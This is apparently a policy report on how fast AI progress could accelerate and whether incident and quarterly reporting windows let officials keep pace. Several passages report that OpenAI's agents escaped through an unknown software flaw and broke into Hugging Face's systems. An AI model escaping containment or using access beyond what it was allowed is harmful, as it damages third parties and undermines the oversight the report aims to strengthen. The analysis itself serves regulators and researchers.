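GPT-6 Astra came out less than five months after GPT-5.5. On the old trend, its time horizon without chain of thought (CoT) should have been about four minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at probably 15 to 40 minutes, which is between two and four years of progress at the earlier pace. The estimate is rough because Astra scored near the top of the test. But even at eight minutes, the low end of the full range, Astra would have passed the forecast for 2028.

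Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no unit of improvement that, like a degree Celsius, always represents the same amount. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) discusses the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual Elo scale. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

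Even so, some jumps are real. A cyberattack might need 100 steps in a row to go right. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would complete the attack in about 37 per cent of attempts (0.99^100). At 99.9 per cent, it would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. The improvement per step is small, but a company defending its network would face a far more dangerous attacker. Officials therefore need to watch for practical thresholds, such as the point where an attack starts to succeed most of the time, as well as for breaks in a curve.

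### What happens if AI does all the AI research?

Chan and colleagues model a feedback loop in which AI researchers improve AI software, and the better software then supplies more or better AI researchers. The amount of hardware stays fixed. The model starts from an equation that economists use for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- **A** is the quality of AI software. It should cover both doing the same work with less computing power and doing work that was impossible before, although nobody knows how best to combine the two.
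- **dA/dt** is how fast software quality is rising.
- **E** is the effective amount of research labour, human or AI.
- **λ** (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice the labour doubles the speed of progress. If it is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work.
- **β** (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A higher β means that each advance makes the next one harder.

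Human research labour grows slowly because companies have to find and train people. Under full automation, however, E rises in proportion to A. If software becomes twice as efficient, for example, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing E with a constant times A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = constant × A^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. As software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

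For their central case, Chan and colleagues average estimates from three subfields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current doubling time for the efficiency of training software.

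A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes about eight and a half doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. The acceleration would be easy to miss at first, because the first three doublings take more than ten months in total. The last three take about two months, which is less than the time between quarterly filings.

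On Bostrom's scale, this looks most like a moderate takeoff. The 17 months start only once AI has automated all AI research, and the model has no threshold for the level of software quality that would count as far beyond human ability.

### How much should we trust the 17 months?

The 17-month figure depends heavily on r. Ho and Whitfill's underlying estimates have central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for the three subfields. Their 90 per cent credible intervals, which should contain the true value with that probability, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, where progress would slow down even if every researcher were automated. If r were 0.73 and β stayed at 1.01, each doubling would take about a fifth longer than the one before.

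The central estimate of λ, 1.40, is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas the standard theory that Ord describes caps λ at 1 because researchers get in one another's way. The high estimate may reflect growth in computing power, which increased quickly in the same years as the research workforce. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could make r look too high.

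If λ were 1 but r stayed the same, β would be about 0.72. The tenfold speed-up would then take about 23 months instead of 17, so the high λ alone doesn't undermine the result. But if the value used for r is too high, the acceleration could disappear.

Other errors could make the estimate too low. Most estimates of r leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which have been important recently. A more capable AI researcher might also be worth more than many mediocre ones. And if METR is right that progress at Anthropic has already doubled in speed, the first doubling could take less than 4.5 months, and halving that time would halve the 17-month total.

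### Why the time between rounds matters

Taken literally, the central case reaches infinite software quality after about 19 months, because each doubling takes less time than the last. Chan and colleagues don't believe this would happen, since some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware has limits. Ord explains what such equations leave out.

Ord looks at the generation time, which is how long one round of the feedback loop takes. In each round, AI researchers find an improvement, build it into a new system, and use that system to work on the next improvement. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number can happen before any given date, so progress can't become infinite by then. Progress can still be faster than exponential if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last.

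If each training run takes three months or more, developers could fit about five consecutive runs into 17 months. In the central case, software quality rises about sixteenfold in the last three months. If developers could pass on improvements only by training a new model, the last model would have to deliver that whole gain at once. In practice, waiting for each run would also slow the feedback loop and lengthen the schedule. Each new model could still be much more capable than the one before, even if the research behind it had progressed smoothly.

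Upgrades to an existing model, such as better tools, take much less time than a new training run, but Ord expects the easy gains from repeated upgrades to run out if the underlying model stays the same.

Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly have several phases. Growth would start at today's rate and speed up as AI shortened each round. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth might settle into a faster but steady exponential, then level off as AI approached some limit. An official who noticed only that growth was speeding up couldn't tell how fast the steady phase would be or when it would start.

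In its forecast for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also adjusted its model to account for training time. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. The group's first milestone is an AI that codes so well that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

One of its forecasters estimated that AI made coding at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months. The same forecaster estimated that the milestone would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up, so the gain would have to grow from 1 to 19. That would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which would put the milestone in spring 2028. Another forecaster put the chance of reaching it by January 2030 at 60 per cent. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

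The group judged that events were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. Mowshowitz, writing after METR's assessment of Anthropic came out in November, thought progress was several months ahead of that scenario. The two judgements are based on different evidence, and the group made its judgement before the METR assessment existed.

### The case for slower change

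Limited computing power may be the most serious obstacle. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many tests. If a lab has enough chips for 100 useful experiments a month, it can run only 100 even with a million AI researchers. Those researchers can choose better experiments and learn more from each, but the benefit of adding more researchers shrinks.

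According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the limited data in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) suggest that software alone couldn't drive an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Greater efficiency wouldn't remove this obstacle, because it would reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier runs by the same proportion.

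Researchers don't know whether experiments have to grow that way. They can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but some ideas work well only at a large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The TasteVal result suggests that AI can get more out of a fixed number of chips by choosing better experiments, although a 2.3-fold gain is small compared with the thousandfold growth possible in the workforce.

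METR's findings at Anthropic weaken the strongest version of this argument. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) points out that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace without running into a limit on computing power. Davidson, a co-author of the Chan paper, still thinks a later bottleneck is plausible and an explosion is "far from inevitable".

Some research tasks may also be hard to automate, which would limit how much AI could speed up research overall. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10 per cent at their usual speed, research would be at most ten times as fast. If people still did half the work, it would be at most twice as fast.

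The remaining work could well be the part that needs judgement. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

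OpenAI's figures are uneven too. In October, its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Coding and mathematics have improved fast partly because a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models on millions of problems. Nobody has an equally quick way to check whether a new research direction is good.

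The recent speed-up may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about version 1.1 of the test, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. While that share was tiny, companies could increase it many times over without buying more chips. A company that raises the share from 1 per cent to 50 per cent multiplies it fiftyfold, but can then at most double it. METR's November figure shows no clear slowdown so far.

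Researchers disagreed about this before the latest results. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier companies. Company staff know more about the newest models, but they also have more reason to believe in them. Because only 25 interviews came from 182 invitations, the study is better evidence of what researchers disagreed about than of how common each view was.

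### Does fast progress in the lab mean fast change outside it?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital has to retrain staff, change its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes before a better model makes much difference to patients, and these steps wouldn't become ten times faster just because AI research did.

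This argument is strong for medicine, law and most other work, where officials might have years to respond after a new capability appears. It is weaker for abilities that need no cooperation from the people they affect, such as the hacking that OpenAI's agents used to break into Hugging Face's systems.

Slow institutions can also be part of the danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the last century's technological progress squeezed into ten years while people think and meet at their usual speed. On that timetable, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They agree with Kapoor and colleagues that institutions won't speed up on their own, but expect technology to force institutions to make decisions anyway.

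### What would each side expect to see next?

The two sides make different predictions about several things that researchers could measure over the next year or two.

| What to measure | If progress is going to accelerate | If it is going to slow |
|---|---|---|
| Progress with computing power held fixed | Doubling times keep getting shorter | Doubling times level off or get longer |
| Size of useful experiments | Small tests keep predicting what works in the largest models | Tests have to grow along with the largest models |
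| Tasks that need judgement | AI-designed evaluations become useful to METR's staff | Scores stay low while coding scores rise |
| Time between rounds of improvement | Falls well below three months | Stays close to the length of a training run |

Computing power is the hardest of these to separate out. Companies are still buying chips quickly, so their models could keep improving rapidly even if software alone couldn't sustain that pace. Kapoor and colleagues' argument could be right whichever column proves correct, so testing it requires different evidence, such as how long businesses take to change their work after a capable model comes out.

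*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, suggests two signs that should make governments rethink plans based on slow progress. One is AI completing software projects that take people several weeks. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was about one working week at its release in September 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months would bring the leading models to four weeks in about April 2027. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent in August was about halfway to the second sign, although RAND and Anthropic may count automated research differently. Ord suggests that governments may also want to require frontier developers to report their generation times, which would show whether rounds of improvement are getting shorter.

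## How much progress fits inside each reporting window?

If AI progress became ten times as fast as it is today, California's 15-day window for incident reports would cover about five months of progress at today's pace, and a quarterly filing would cover two and a half years. Other delays add to the information lag. With those included, quarterly filings could leave officials badly behind on AI's hacking capabilities even if progress were only 1.3 times as fast as today.

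The calculations below are our own. They use published estimates where these exist and stated guesses where they don't.

### Converting a window into progress

The progress that fits inside a reporting window is the window's length multiplied by the pace of progress relative to today's. If progress is ten times faster than today, a 15-day window holds 15 × 10 = 150 days of progress at today's pace, or about five months.

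| Reporting window | Today's pace | 3 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 day | 3 days | 10 days | 1 month |
| 72 hours | 3 days | 9 days | 1 month | 3 months |
| 15 days | 15 days | 45 days | 5 months | 15 months |
| Three months | 3 months | 9 months | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to beat the UK AI Security Institute's weakly defended test network. GPT-6 Astra, which beat the institute's hardened network, came 149 days later. At ten times today's pace, the same progress would take just under 15 days, so officials could fall that far behind while a developer was still within its 15-day reporting window.

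Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the curve stayed the same. Progress could therefore be this fast without an intelligence explosion.

On one view, the 30-fold column is closer to an upper limit. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a formula in which AI labour can only partly make up for a shortage of computing power. With the values in its example, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Other values would give a different limit.

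The shortest windows hold little progress at any of these speeds, but they start only after an incident.

### Quarterly filings while progress accelerates

The table assumes a constant pace, but automation would probably raise the pace gradually. In the central case of the model by Chan and colleagues, AI does all AI research, software quality (A) first doubles after 4.5 months, and the growth rate rises in proportion to A^0.39. If A starts at 1, solving that equation gives its value after t months:

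A(t) = (1 − t/T)^(−1/0.39)

T is the time at which the formula reaches infinity. The length of the first doubling determines it:

2 = (1 − 4.5/T)^(−1/0.39)

1 − 4.5/T = 2^(−0.39) ≈ 0.763

T ≈ 4.5/0.237 ≈ 19 months

At month 12, for example, software quality is (1 − 12/19)^(−1/0.39), or about 13 times its starting level.

The next table compares this with two other cases. In the steady case, returns to research effort (r) are exactly 1, so quality keeps doubling every 4.5 months. In the slowing case, r is 0.73, the low end of one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals. If β is still 1.01 and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, then A(t) = (1 + t/21.6)^3.67.

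| Filing at month | Accelerating case (r = 1.39) | Gain since the last filing | Steady case (r = 1) | Slowing case (r = 0.73) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.6-fold | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.7-fold | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 5.2 | 2.0-fold | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 13 | 2.5-fold | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 54 | 4.2-fold | 10 | 6.9 |
| 18 | 1,900 | 35-fold | 16 | 9.2 |

In the steady case, software improves 1.6-fold every quarter. In the slowing case, the quarterly gain falls from 1.6-fold to 1.3-fold, so each filing misses less progress than the one before.

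The three cases are almost identical for the first six months, so an official with two perfectly accurate filings couldn't tell whether progress was about to speed up or slow down. If the measurements could be off by 50 per cent, the accelerating case would be distinguishable from the steady one only after about ten months, and the difference would first appear in the month-12 filing. Software would then improve another fourfold before the next filing.

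Preparation time widens the gap. If each filing takes two weeks to prepare, then just before the month-15 filing arrives, officials' latest description covers software from about month 11.5, which had a quality of 11. By then, the company's software has a quality of 54, five times as high. In the steady case, it would be only 1.7 times as high.

The 35-fold gain in the last quarter is an artefact of the formula, because month 18 is so close to T that small changes in the inputs cause large changes in the result. If the first doubling took 4.8 months instead of 4.5, the last quarter's gain would be about ninefold. If it took 4.2 months, the formula would reach infinity before the month-18 filing. Under the same changes, the previous quarter's gain ranges only from 3.2-fold to 6.7-fold.

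Real progress can't follow the curve to infinity, so the month-18 figure is mainly a sign that the model is no longer useful. The figures up to about month 15 are more reliable.

The accelerating case may not happen. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress: AI becoming able to do more research tasks, and AI doing more research with the same computing power. An intelligence explosion requires both to be fast enough. The second kind is probably the bottleneck, and Tadepalli's central estimate of its returns is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the paper's simulations.

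Replacing 1.39 with 1.07 in the formula, with β unchanged, gives a software quality of about 20 at month 18. The last quarter's gain is then 1.7-fold, barely more than in the steady case. Tadepalli's model also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, and such a shortage could make acceleration even less likely.

### Adding up the whole delay

To compare whole routes, we need an estimate for every stage of the information lag:

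- **Quarterly filing, 118 days:** the developer takes 45 days to measure the capability, the average with quarterly tests that never miss. The next filing date is another 45 days away on average. Writing the report takes 14 days, and officials take 14 more to understand it.
- **Incident report, 81 days:** something goes wrong after 42 days, and the developer takes 10 more to connect its model to the event. California's window adds 15 days, and officials need 14. The first two figures come from the Hugging Face break-in, counting from the first signs in late May.
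- **Release test, 74 days:** staff use the model for 35 days before officials get it, officials test it for 25 days, and the testers take 14 days to brief people who can act. The 35 days assume that the company uses the model internally for 42 days, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and gives officials access a week before release. The 25 days are the time from Astra's unveiling to the UK institute's first published finding, so the testing itself may have been quicker.

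The 14 days that officials need in each route are a guess. The release figure is probably too low, because it is counted from when staff first use the model, and the capability may have appeared earlier, during training.

The next table converts these totals into equivalent progress at today's pace for a slow case (today's pace), a moderate case (three times today's pace) and a fast case (ten times today's pace). These cases don't correspond to Bostrom's categories.

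| Route | Longest delay | Slow case | Moderate case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly filing | Measuring the capability and waiting for the filing date, 45 days each | 4 months | 12 months | 3.2 years |
| Incident report | Waiting for something to go wrong, 42 days | 2.7 months | 8 months | 2.2 years |
| Release test | Internal use before officials get access, 35 days | 2.4 months | 7 months | 2 years |

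For incident reports, the legal window accounts for less than a fifth of the total. That total is a best case, because most capability jumps would never lead to a reportable incident.

As AI speeds up, a different step could become the longest delay. If, in the fast case, AI also made developers' testing and report writing ten times as fast, the quarterly route would shrink from 118 days to about 65. Waiting for the filing date would take up 45 of those days, and better tools can't bring that date forward because it is fixed. They also wouldn't shorten the release route much if the company still waited six weeks to release the model.

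The length of internal use varies a lot between models. If it lasted six months, as it did for GPT-4, the release route would take about 212 days. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that such periods have shortened since then, and that outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release. OpenAI may have used the model internally for longer. If three weeks were the whole period, the route would take 53 days, and the officials' testing would be the longest stage.

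### At what pace does each route stop giving warning?

A report stops being a useful warning when AI has advanced so much in the meantime that officials are preparing for the wrong thing. The pace at which this happens depends on how large a gap they can tolerate:

highest useful pace = tolerable gap / total delay

For hacking, five months is a reasonable limit on the reporting gap, because Mythos Preview and Astra were five months apart. A year may be tolerable for abilities that would have little effect until hospitals, courts or businesses adopted them.

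| Route | Highest useful pace with a five-month limit | With a one-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly filing | 1.3 times today's | 3.1 times today's |
| Incident report | 1.9 times today's | 4.5 times today's |
| Release test | 2.0 times today's | 4.9 times today's |

In the accelerating case, progress reaches 1.3 times its starting pace after about four months and double its starting pace after nine and a half. So for hacking, quarterly filings would stop giving useful warning before the second one arrived, and release tests would stop doing so a little before month 10. With the one-year limit, quarterly filings would give useful warning until about month 13 and release tests until about month 15.

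These limits cover only how long officials take to learn of a capability, not how long they take to respond.

A voluntary warning can be faster than any of the three routes. On 29 March 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that its unreleased Mythos model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. That was 33 days after staff began using the model, and the warnings may have started earlier. Adding 14 days for officials to understand the warning gives a delay of at most 47 days. With that delay, the gap would stay under five months until progress reached about 3.2 times today's pace. But another company might choose not to warn officials.

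### Can officials extrapolate between reports?

As long as progress stays on trend, officials can extrapolate from the last report, so a late filing does little harm even when progress is fast. If software improves 1.6-fold every quarter, for example, they can multiply last quarter's figure by 1.6.

Mythos Preview offers some support for this view. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz describes an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who found that the model broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not the trend for the industry. If Naam is right, Anthropic had moved from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead, and anyone following the whole industry would have expected some company to build a model that good. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questions whether the analysis is meaningful.

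Even if Naam is right about general ability, Mythos Preview's hacking ability was ahead of the industry trend. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. An official who had received every filing on time and extrapolated the trend correctly would still have expected Mythos Preview's abilities about seven months later than they arrived.

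The break was mainly in writing attacks for known software flaws. Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in discovering flaws, because companies using the model had also sharply increased their spending on looking for them.

Trends can also change faster than officials can measure them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that models complete with 80 per cent reliability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

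AISI's tests were also becoming too easy to measure further progress. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit on how much text it could process.

A model can also improve between reports without a new release. AISI received a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview, which completed the simulated attack on the weakly defended network in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. The newer snapshot also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. Officials relying on the first result would have underestimated the newer snapshot, which had the same model name.

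Developers have better data than officials but still forecast poorly. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected rivals to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. Less than a month later, GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack as Mythos Preview in two of ten attempts, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported. Anthropic's forecast looks less wrong given Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5.5 was close to the early version of Mythos Preview but clearly behind the April version at writing attacks.

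Another problem is that officials mostly have to estimate trends from released models. If every company released its models six weeks after first using them, the public trend would run six weeks late but have the right slope. If the delay grew from six weeks to six months over one year, the public would see only about seven and a half months of progress in those twelve months. AI progress would appear to slow by almost 40 per cent even though its real pace hadn't changed. Delaney and colleagues think companies may become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors could use them, so a growing delay is plausible.

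An accurate forecast of a benchmark score may still miss what matters in practice. The podcast host Rob Wiblin was undecided about whether people had overstated Mythos's abilities, but he argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that straight lines on graphs can hide huge jumps in practical impact.

Extrapolation would also fail badly if progress followed the accelerating case. An official who projected the growth of the first six months forward would expect a software quality of about 7 at month 12 and about 11 at month 15, but the true figures would be 13 and 54.

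A more flexible forecast might do better, but the official would have to guess the shape of the curve. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about that shape, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Growth of 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after is speeding up, but that pattern could continue without ever reaching infinity. More frequent filings would give officials more points on the curve, but they would still have to guess how it continues.

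## Would shorter deadlines help?

Shorter deadlines would help in the few cases where a danger is still spreading when the report arrives and the recipient can do something about it. They would do little for capability jumps, because a jump doesn't trigger a reporting deadline. Changing what triggers the deadline could get reports to officials weeks earlier, compared with days for shortening it. If officials did receive reports much earlier, the main delay would become the time they take to understand and act on them.

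### Why 15 days looks slow

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours, according to KQED. The agents had escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetches software packages, and anyone running the same software would have wanted to know about it that day. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, but other companies may need a warning much sooner.

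California's legislature made a similar argument in SB 53, which says, according to the text in AGORA, that timely incident reports let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" and threaten the public. But the law's definition of an incident excludes almost every new capability until it has caused harm.

Cutting California's window to 72 hours would also add little work for companies. New York's 72-hour rule takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same definition of an incident, so developers covered by both laws will have to report that fast anyway. California's officials would hear about incidents up to 12 days sooner.

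### How other industries set their deadlines

The table shows US federal deadlines as of 2025. They come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's notification rule, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, the banking regulators' 2021 rule on computer-security incidents, and the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) rules for drug trials.

| Field | What starts the clock | Deadline |
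|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | The plant declares an emergency | 1 hour |
| Nuclear plants | The plant begins a shutdown that its safety limits require | 4 hours |
| Nuclear plants | The plant's main safety barriers are seriously degraded | 8 hours |
| Banks | The bank determines that a serious computer-security incident has occurred | 36 hours |
| Critical infrastructure | The operator reasonably believes that a significant cyber incident has occurred | 72 hours |
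| Drug trials | The company first receives information about an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused | 7 days |
| Drug trials | The company determines that other serious safety information qualifies | 15 days |

The 72-hour reporting duty for critical infrastructure takes effect only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule. CISA proposed one in 2024 and later postponed the final version to May 2026. Even if the rule is now in force, there is little experience of how well it works.

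The nuclear deadlines mostly depend on how fast harm could spread. A plant must call within an hour of declaring an emergency, but it has 60 days to send a written report on most reportable events. Operators can therefore raise the alarm before they understand what went wrong. Banks can also report quickly because the first notice has no required form and can be very short.

Drug safety deadlines depend more on severity. A company has seven days to report a possible death after receiving the information. For less urgent findings, the 15 days start only once the company decides that the findings qualify, so much of the investigation may happen before then.

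California's 15-day deadline is long for an attack that takes hours, and it may be too short to fully explain how hundreds of agents behaved.

Nuclear plants also have a deadline for recognising an emergency, which the AI rules lack. A plant must be able to assess and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of its operators seeing the relevant signs. It then has one hour to call the regulator, for a total of at most 75 minutes. This works because each plant has a list, agreed in advance, of the instrument readings and events that count as an emergency, so operators don't have to debate the definition during one.

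### How much time would each change gain?

The next table shows the effect of changing one or two stages at a time in the 81-day incident route and the 118-day quarterly route described earlier. The last column shows how fast progress could get before officials fell more than five months behind, measured at today's pace. Five months is the limit used earlier for hacking.

| Rule | Total delay | Highest useful pace |
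|---|---|---|
| Incident report, 15-day window | 81 days | 1.9 times today's |
| Incident report, 72-hour window | 69 days | 2.2 times |
| Report within 15 days of the first warning signs | 29 days | 5.2 times |
| Report within 72 hours of the first warning signs | 17 days | About 9 times |
| Quarterly filing, quarterly tests | 118 days | 1.3 times |
| Monthly filing, quarterly tests | 88 days | 1.7 times |
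| Monthly filing, monthly tests | 58 days | 2.6 times |

Cutting the incident window from 15 days to three would shorten the whole delay by only 15 per cent. Keeping the 15 days but counting them from the first warning signs would shorten it by almost two thirds, because the count would start before the break-in and before OpenAI connected its agents to it.

Those early-trigger figures are optimistic because they depend on staff recognising warning signs. OpenAI's staff saw signs in May, but these didn't alert the leaders who handled the July outage. A rule can help by naming such signs in advance, but someone still has to pass the warning on.

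In the 17-day row, officials take 14 days. That 14-day figure is a guess, but any plausible value would make the officials who receive reports the slowest part of a fast reporting system.

### What can California do with a report?

California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but the reporting section of SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, sets no deadline for this review. The office may pass reports to other state or federal bodies, but it must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

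The section also gives the office no power to inspect a developer's systems, demand answers or stop a model. The Attorney General can seek penalties for violations, but this is slow and happens after the event. Federal law gives CISA more power, at least on paper. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report a cyber incident, it can ask for information and issue a subpoena if the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours.

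Weak powers to demand information limit officials even when an event is public. Members of Congress demanded that OpenAI provide key records about the Hugging Face break-in, "to little avail", as Mission Local put it. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated with OpenAI's permission, agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated or fixed the problem. A faster first report wouldn't have given officials the records or an assessment of OpenAI's response.

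A future report might not go to California. The office can designate a federal rule as an acceptable substitute if the rule's reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's, even if it doesn't require anyone to send the state a copy. This could be an improvement if the federal agency had more expertise, but state officials would then depend on that agency to tell them about reports.

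The state is gaining some expertise. Michael Chen, one of the writers of the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, according to the author notes in Ziosi. Another of its writers went to Anthropic, which suggests that the state must compete with AI companies for such people. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The reporting portal is run through the state's cybersecurity centre, which seems better suited to handling reports of hacking than reports of a model that can help design a virus.

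The EU has a similar staffing problem. The chairs of its Code wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall. It isn't clear how close the unit has come to 100. In their statement, published with the European Commission's safety chapter, the chairs also complained that existing staff constantly had to meet urgent deadlines. Shorter reporting windows would give the same people more urgent work, so the EU would have to hire more staff first.

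### From the break-in to the lawsuit

California's response to the Hugging Face break-in shows how long a government can take to act after an incident is reported. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

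| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after OpenAI announced its role |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | 0 |
| 10 August | A state legislative committee holds a hearing | 20 |
| 18 September | Newsom gives the order to state agencies | 59 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 118 |
| 18 November | The state publishes proposals for stronger rules | 120 |

The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, 128 days before the lawsuit. Even with a perfect report that day, the state would have learned of OpenAI's role only ten days sooner than it did. The other 118 days passed after OpenAI's role was public knowledge. If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is today, those 118 days would contain more than three years of progress at today's pace.

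A lawsuit is a poor measure of how fast a government can act in an emergency, because lawyers need time to gather evidence. But California had no faster formal tool designed for the situation. According to the Governor of California's announcement, the November proposals would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. With that power, receiving a report a few days earlier could matter.

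The legislature will learn about incidents more slowly still. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the office's first annual summary as due on 1 January 2027. An incident that the office reviewed in January 2026 would be almost a year old by then. The summary must also be anonymised, and it is hard to do that and keep it informative when only a handful of companies train frontier models.

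The summary may also contain very little. The state decided that the Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify for mandatory reporting, so the summary doesn't have to include it. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A summary with no incidents could mean that nothing qualified or that companies had failed to report.

### Can California widen the trigger?

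OpenAI asked California on 21 August to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. TNW reports that developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" might cover an attempt that staff stopped in time. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks.

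The request came in the last days of the legislative session. The state still hadn't widened the reporting trigger by mid-November, when its proposals included expanded incident reporting. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The published summary of the proposals doesn't define which new incidents would count.

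SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a wider trigger. It would have required a report within 72 hours of certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if the harm hadn't happened. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Wiener has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and a company could have disputed whether the break-in raised the risk of a disaster large enough to count, but the state would at least have had grounds to argue that a report was due.

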